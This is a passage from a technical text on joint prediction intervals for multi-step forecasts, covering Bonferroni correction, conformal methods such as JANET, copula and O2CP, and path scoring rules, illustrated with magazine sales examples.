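Take the exponential smoothing example again, with a level of 500 copies, σ = 10 and α = 0.5. The forecast for the year is 6,000 copies. Each shock affects its own month in full and every later month by half, so the first month's shock adds 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5 times its size to the total, and the last month's shock adds only its own size. The variance of the total is therefore

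10² × (1² + 1.5² + 2² + … + 6.5²) = 20,450,

which gives a standard deviation of 143 copies. The table compares this with two shortcuts that use only the monthly intervals.

| Calculation | Standard deviation | 90% interval for the year | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the shocks | 143 | 5,765 to 6,235 | 90% |
| Adding monthly variances, as if months were independent | 53 | 5,912 to 6,088 | 46% |
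| Adding up the monthly limits | 182 | 5,701 to 6,299 | 96% |

Adding up the monthly limits gives the right interval for the total only if the monthly errors are perfectly correlated. Here they are correlated strongly enough that the interval is only 27% too wide. With α = 0, shocks would not persist, and adding the limits would give an interval 3.5 times as wide as it should be.

Dependence can also make a total less uncertain. In the nearest-neighbour simulation of magazine sales, high sales in month 9 tend to lower the forecast for month 10. The two-month total has a standard deviation of 9.1 copies, compared with 10.5 if the months were independent.

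With simulated paths, the planner adds up the months within each path and takes quantiles of the totals. Direct models don't produce paths, but the planner can still add up each complete row of the backtest error table. For the origin at month 5, the errors of 3, −3 and 11 sum to an error of 11 for the three-month total. Quantiles of these sums set the interval. The drawback is again that the errors overlap, so 49 annual errors cover only five separate years.

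Totals over many magazines work the same way. If 100 magazines each have a standard deviation of 10 copies and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their combined sales have a standard deviation of 330 copies, compared with 100 if they were independent.

### Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to cover the whole path is the Bonferroni correction, which widens each monthly interval. The probability of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate miss probabilities. If each of twelve intervals misses with probability 10%/12, or about 0.83%, the probability of at least one miss is at most 10%, however the months are related.

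*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) applies the split conformal rule to recurrent neural networks, which read a series one step at a time, with α/*H* in place of α at each horizon. It treats each whole series as one observation and assumes that the series are exchangeable. Twelve horizons at a joint level of 90% therefore require at least 119 calibration series, which for a planner with one magazine means 119 separate years of data.

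The table shows how often whole paths stayed inside their intervals in the tests, with and without the correction. The third column shows the rate expected if misses were independent.

| Data | Horizons | If misses were independent | Separate 90% intervals | With Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 | 81% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Brain signals (EEG) | 10 | 35% | 59.4% | 96.5% |
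| UK Covid-19 cases | 50 | 0.5% | 55.5% | 89.7% |

The Covid-19 result looks better than the theory allows. Covering 50 horizons requires 499 calibration series, but there were only 100, so the intervals should have been infinitely wide. The reported intervals are finite, probably because the software used the largest calibration error instead, which guarantees joint coverage of only about 50%.

Whether Bonferroni intervals are too conservative, as researchers often say, depends on how correlated the errors are. If misses are independent, twelve corrected intervals have joint coverage of 90.4%, just above the 90% target. If the errors are almost perfectly correlated, joint coverage is about 99%. In both cases, if the errors are normal, the corrected intervals are 60% wider than separate 90% intervals.

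They are also a poor way to bound a total. Adding up the corrected limits in the exponential smoothing example gives 6,000 ± 479 copies, which is about twice as wide as necessary for the annual total.

### One multiplier for the whole path

A less wasteful method reduces each past path to one number, its worst error relative to what is normal at that horizon. English, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2024), in *JANET*, calibrate it as follows:

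1. Estimate the typical size of the error at each horizon, using data outside the calibration set.
2. For each calibration path, divide every absolute error by the typical size at its horizon, and keep the largest ratio.
3. Take the usual conformal quantile of these largest ratios.
4. Multiply the typical size at each horizon by that quantile to get the half-widths.

Suppose the typical error sizes for three months are 10, 11.2 and 12.2 copies, and one past path had errors of 8, −14 and 20. The ratios of absolute error to typical size are 0.8, 1.25 and 1.64, so the path's score is the largest, 1.64. If the 90% quantile of all such scores is 2.1, the intervals' half-widths are 21, 24 and 26 copies.

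This needs only nine calibration paths for a 90% level because the planner calibrates one number instead of twelve. The multiplier also adapts to the dependence between errors. For twelve normal errors, it is 2.62 standard deviations if they are independent and 1.64 if they are perfectly correlated, whereas Bonferroni always uses 2.64. Overfitting in step 1 does little harm if it shrinks every typical size by the same factor, because the multiplier then grows to compensate.

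English and colleagues tested this on Covid-19 cases in UK regions, ten days ahead. With the same kind of recurrent network, their intervals were 26% narrower than Bonferroni intervals. Their joint coverage was 88.75%, compared with 92.5% for Bonferroni. That is a difference of three of the 80 test regions, so the reduction in width is much better established than the difference in coverage.

For a single series, the method cuts the calibration period into blocks and moves blocks from one end to the other to create artificial alternative paths. The coverage guarantee is only approximate and requires a stationary series and a good forecaster. On US economic growth four quarters ahead, with a target of 80%, joint coverage was 79%, against 83% for Bonferroni. These figures come from 100 overlapping windows, which isn't enough data to tell the two methods apart.

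**Bootstrap joint regions.** Wolf and Wunderli calculate the same largest ratio on simulated data. They generate an artificial history and its continuation, refit the model on the history, forecast the continuation, and divide the errors by the refitted model's standard errors. They recommend repeating this at least 1,000 times. In the simulations where separate intervals contained the whole path 30% to 64% of the time, these regions contained between 88.5% and 90.5% of twelve-step paths, even when the forecasting model had the wrong form.

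All of those processes were stationary, so the results don't show how the method performs after a break. The method is also slow. With a simple ARIMA model, it took 91 minutes in the test on economic growth, compared with 7 for English and colleagues' method. Refitting a large network a thousand times would be much harder.

**Allowing a few misses.** If a contract tolerates one or two bad months, the planner can use the second- or third-largest ratio in each path instead of the largest. For one of Wolf and Wunderli's processes, the average width of a twelve-step region was 5.9 with no misses allowed, 4.7 with one and 3.9 with two. Separate 90% intervals averaged 3.7. The small gap between the last two widths is expected, because if misses are independent, twelve separate 90% intervals have at most two misses 89% of the time. A planner who can accept two bad months a year may therefore hardly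 need a joint method.

**Boxes and ellipsoids.** All the regions above are boxes, with one interval per month, so the planner can easily see when a month falls outside. Ellipsoids can have a smaller volume. On the Texas wind data, He and Yang's three-hour and ten-hour ellipsoids were 17% and 13% smaller than Bonferroni boxes, measured by the *H*-th root of the volume. But the planner loses this advantage by reading monthly limits off an ellipsoid. For twelve independent normal errors, a 90% ellipsoid extends 4.3 standard deviations in each month's direction, while a 90% box extends 2.6.

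### Copulas

A copula joins separate distributions into one. Let *F*₁, …, *F*₁₂ be the predictive distributions for the twelve months. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution *F* with these monthly distributions can be written as

*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₂) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*₁), …, *F*₁₂(*x*₁₂)).

The copula *C* describes only the dependence between months, such as how often a month near its 90% quantile follows another such month. If the months are independent, *C* multiplies the twelve probabilities.

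This suits direct models and pretrained forecasters that return separate quantiles for each date. The planner finds the quantile level at which each past outcome fell and keeps the levels from one origin together. Suppose the outcomes after one origin fell at the 90%, 80% and 85% levels. If next quarter's quantiles at those levels are 560, 545 and 570 copies, they form one possible path, with a total of 1,675. Repeating this for every past origin produces a set of paths and their totals. If the history covers few separate years, the estimated dependence between dates will be rough.

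*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) uses a copula to set joint intervals. The method estimates the distribution of errors at each horizon from half of the calibration series. It uses the other half to estimate how the ranks of those errors occur together, then searches for one level per horizon such that at least 90% of paths have error ranks below the levels at every horizon. The joint guarantee again requires exchangeable series. For Covid-19 cases 50 days ahead, the intervals were 33% narrower than Bonferroni's and covered 90.5% of paths on average.

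However, splitting the calibration data leaves fewer series for each part. With 100 calibration series, coverage fell below 90% in one of three Covid-19 trials. In a ten-day test by English and colleagues, the copula method covered only 85% of paths with one network and 79% with another. Its main advantage over the single multiplier is that it can choose a different level for each horizon, which probably helps little unless the planner has hundreds of series.

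### O2CP

Many planners need only correct coverage in each month, but could still use the relationship between months to set better widths. Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025), in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, propose O2CP for this purpose. It doesn't promise joint coverage. It starts from an online method such as ACI, which keeps a working miss rate for each horizon, and adds a second step:

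1. Around each working rate, define a range of permitted rates. If the rate is 8% and the permitted deviation is half, the range is 4% to 12%. The range shrinks to a point as the rate approaches 0% or 100%.
2. For each past forecast, find the largest miss rate at which the interval would still have contained the outcome. A low value means that the outcome was hard to cover.
3. Collect these values for whole past paths, giving more weight to origins where the forecasts resembled the current ones.
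4. Choose one permitted rate per horizon. The objective combines pinball loss, which pulls each rate towards the level that would have given the right coverage on similar paths, with a penalty for paths that miss at too many horizons.

ACI's long-run guarantee still holds because the working rate moves after every actual hit or miss, and the second step can no longer adjust anything once that rate reaches zero.

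Li and colleagues added this step to ACI, DtACI and PID control on five datasets. The table shows the change in average interval width (or area, for vehicles and cyclones).

| Data | ACI | DtACI | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle paths | −16% | −8% | −10% |
| Cyclone tracks | −2% | −3% | +2% |
| Flu hospital admissions | −10% | −8% | −14% |
| Weather | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| Electricity demand | 0% | −1% | −8% |

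A measure of performance in the worst stretch of time improved in all 15 cases, but average calibration over eleven nominal levels got worse in five, including all three on vehicle paths. Some of the narrowing there may therefore reflect lower coverage.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from linking the horizons. Step 3 gives more weight to similar situations, which could improve the intervals at each horizon even without the penalty in step 4. Comparing ACI with its extended version doesn't separate the two effects. The paper also reports much narrower intervals than those from Bonferroni and the copula method, but those methods aim to cover the whole path, so their intervals should be wider.

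### Scoring whole paths

Averaging the CRPS over months cannot reveal wrong dependence, because it uses each month's distribution separately. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) names two scores that forecasters commonly use for simulated paths instead. The energy score extends the CRPS to paths:

E‖*X* − *y*‖ − ½E‖*X* − *X*′‖.

Here *y* is the actual path, *X* and *X*′ are independent simulated paths, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two paths, treated as points with one coordinate per month. The variogram score looks at the differences between months. For each pair of months *i* and *j*, it calculates

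(|*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*|^*p* − E|*Xᵢ* − *Xⱼ*|^*p*)²

and adds up the results. If a forecaster treats related months as independent, the simulated months differ from one another too much, and the score rises.

Suppose two months have normal errors with equal standard deviations, and a forecaster gets both monthly distributions right but assumes the two errors are uncorrelated. The table shows how much worse this forecast's expected scores are than those of the correct forecast.

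| True correlation | Energy score | Variogram score, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.7% worse | 14% worse |
| 0.83 | 3.3% worse | 172% worse |

These are the correlations between months 1 and 2 and between months 11 and 12 in the exponential smoothing example. The energy score changes little because the distance between two paths depends mostly on how far apart they are in each month. Proper scores often penalize errors this lightly. With a correlation of 0.83, making both standard deviations a third too small would also raise the energy score by 3.3%. The planner would notice that mistake because monthly coverage would fall from 90% to 73%, but getting the dependence between months wrong leaves monthly coverage unchanged.

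Larger percentage changes do not by themselves make a score better at picking the right forecast. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) reproduces an earlier result by Pinson and Tastu that made the energy score look insensitive to dependence. It then shows that a modified version of the score, with much larger relative changes, was not necessarily better at telling forecasts apart. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) provides more direct evidence by comparing four scores on financial data. The energy score was generally the weakest, and the variogram score with *p* = 0.5 identified the wrong model least often. With *p* = 2, the variogram score sometimes separated models strongly but often favoured the wrong one.

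The variogram score cannot detect a bias that is the same in every month. Adding 50 copies to every month of every simulated path leaves the differences between months unchanged, so the score stays the same. The planner should therefore use it alongside the CRPS for each month.

Another option is to calculate the energy score on small groups of neighbouring points and average the results. In a simulation in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024), this detected wrong dependence better than a single energy score over all points. But a score that compares only neighbours can miss errors in longer-range dependence, such as that caused by a shock that lasts all year.

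### Checking calibration with ranks

The PIT histogram also has a version for paths. The planner reduces each simulated path and the actual path to a single number, then ranks the actual number among the simulated ones. If the forecasts are right, all ranks are equally likely.

The errors this check can detect depend on the number used to rank the paths. Ranking them by their first month gives a flat histogram even if the dependence between months is wrong. Ranking them by their total works much better for the paper contract. If the forecaster in the exponential smoothing example treats months as independent, the actual total falls in the lowest or highest tenth of simulated totals 63% of the time, instead of the expected 20%. But even a flat histogram of totals doesn't show that the path is right, since a forecaster can get the annual spread right and the timing within the year wrong.

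Ten years of monthly data contain only ten separate annual paths, which is enough to detect some faults. If the planner rejects a 90% interval for the annual total when it contains six or fewer of the ten annual totals, a correct interval fails this test about 1% of the time, and the one that treats months as independent fails 89% of the time. The fault in the interval made by adding up monthly limits is much harder to detect, because distinguishing its 96% coverage from 90% would take about 140 separate years, or many magazines whose sales don't all rise and fall together.
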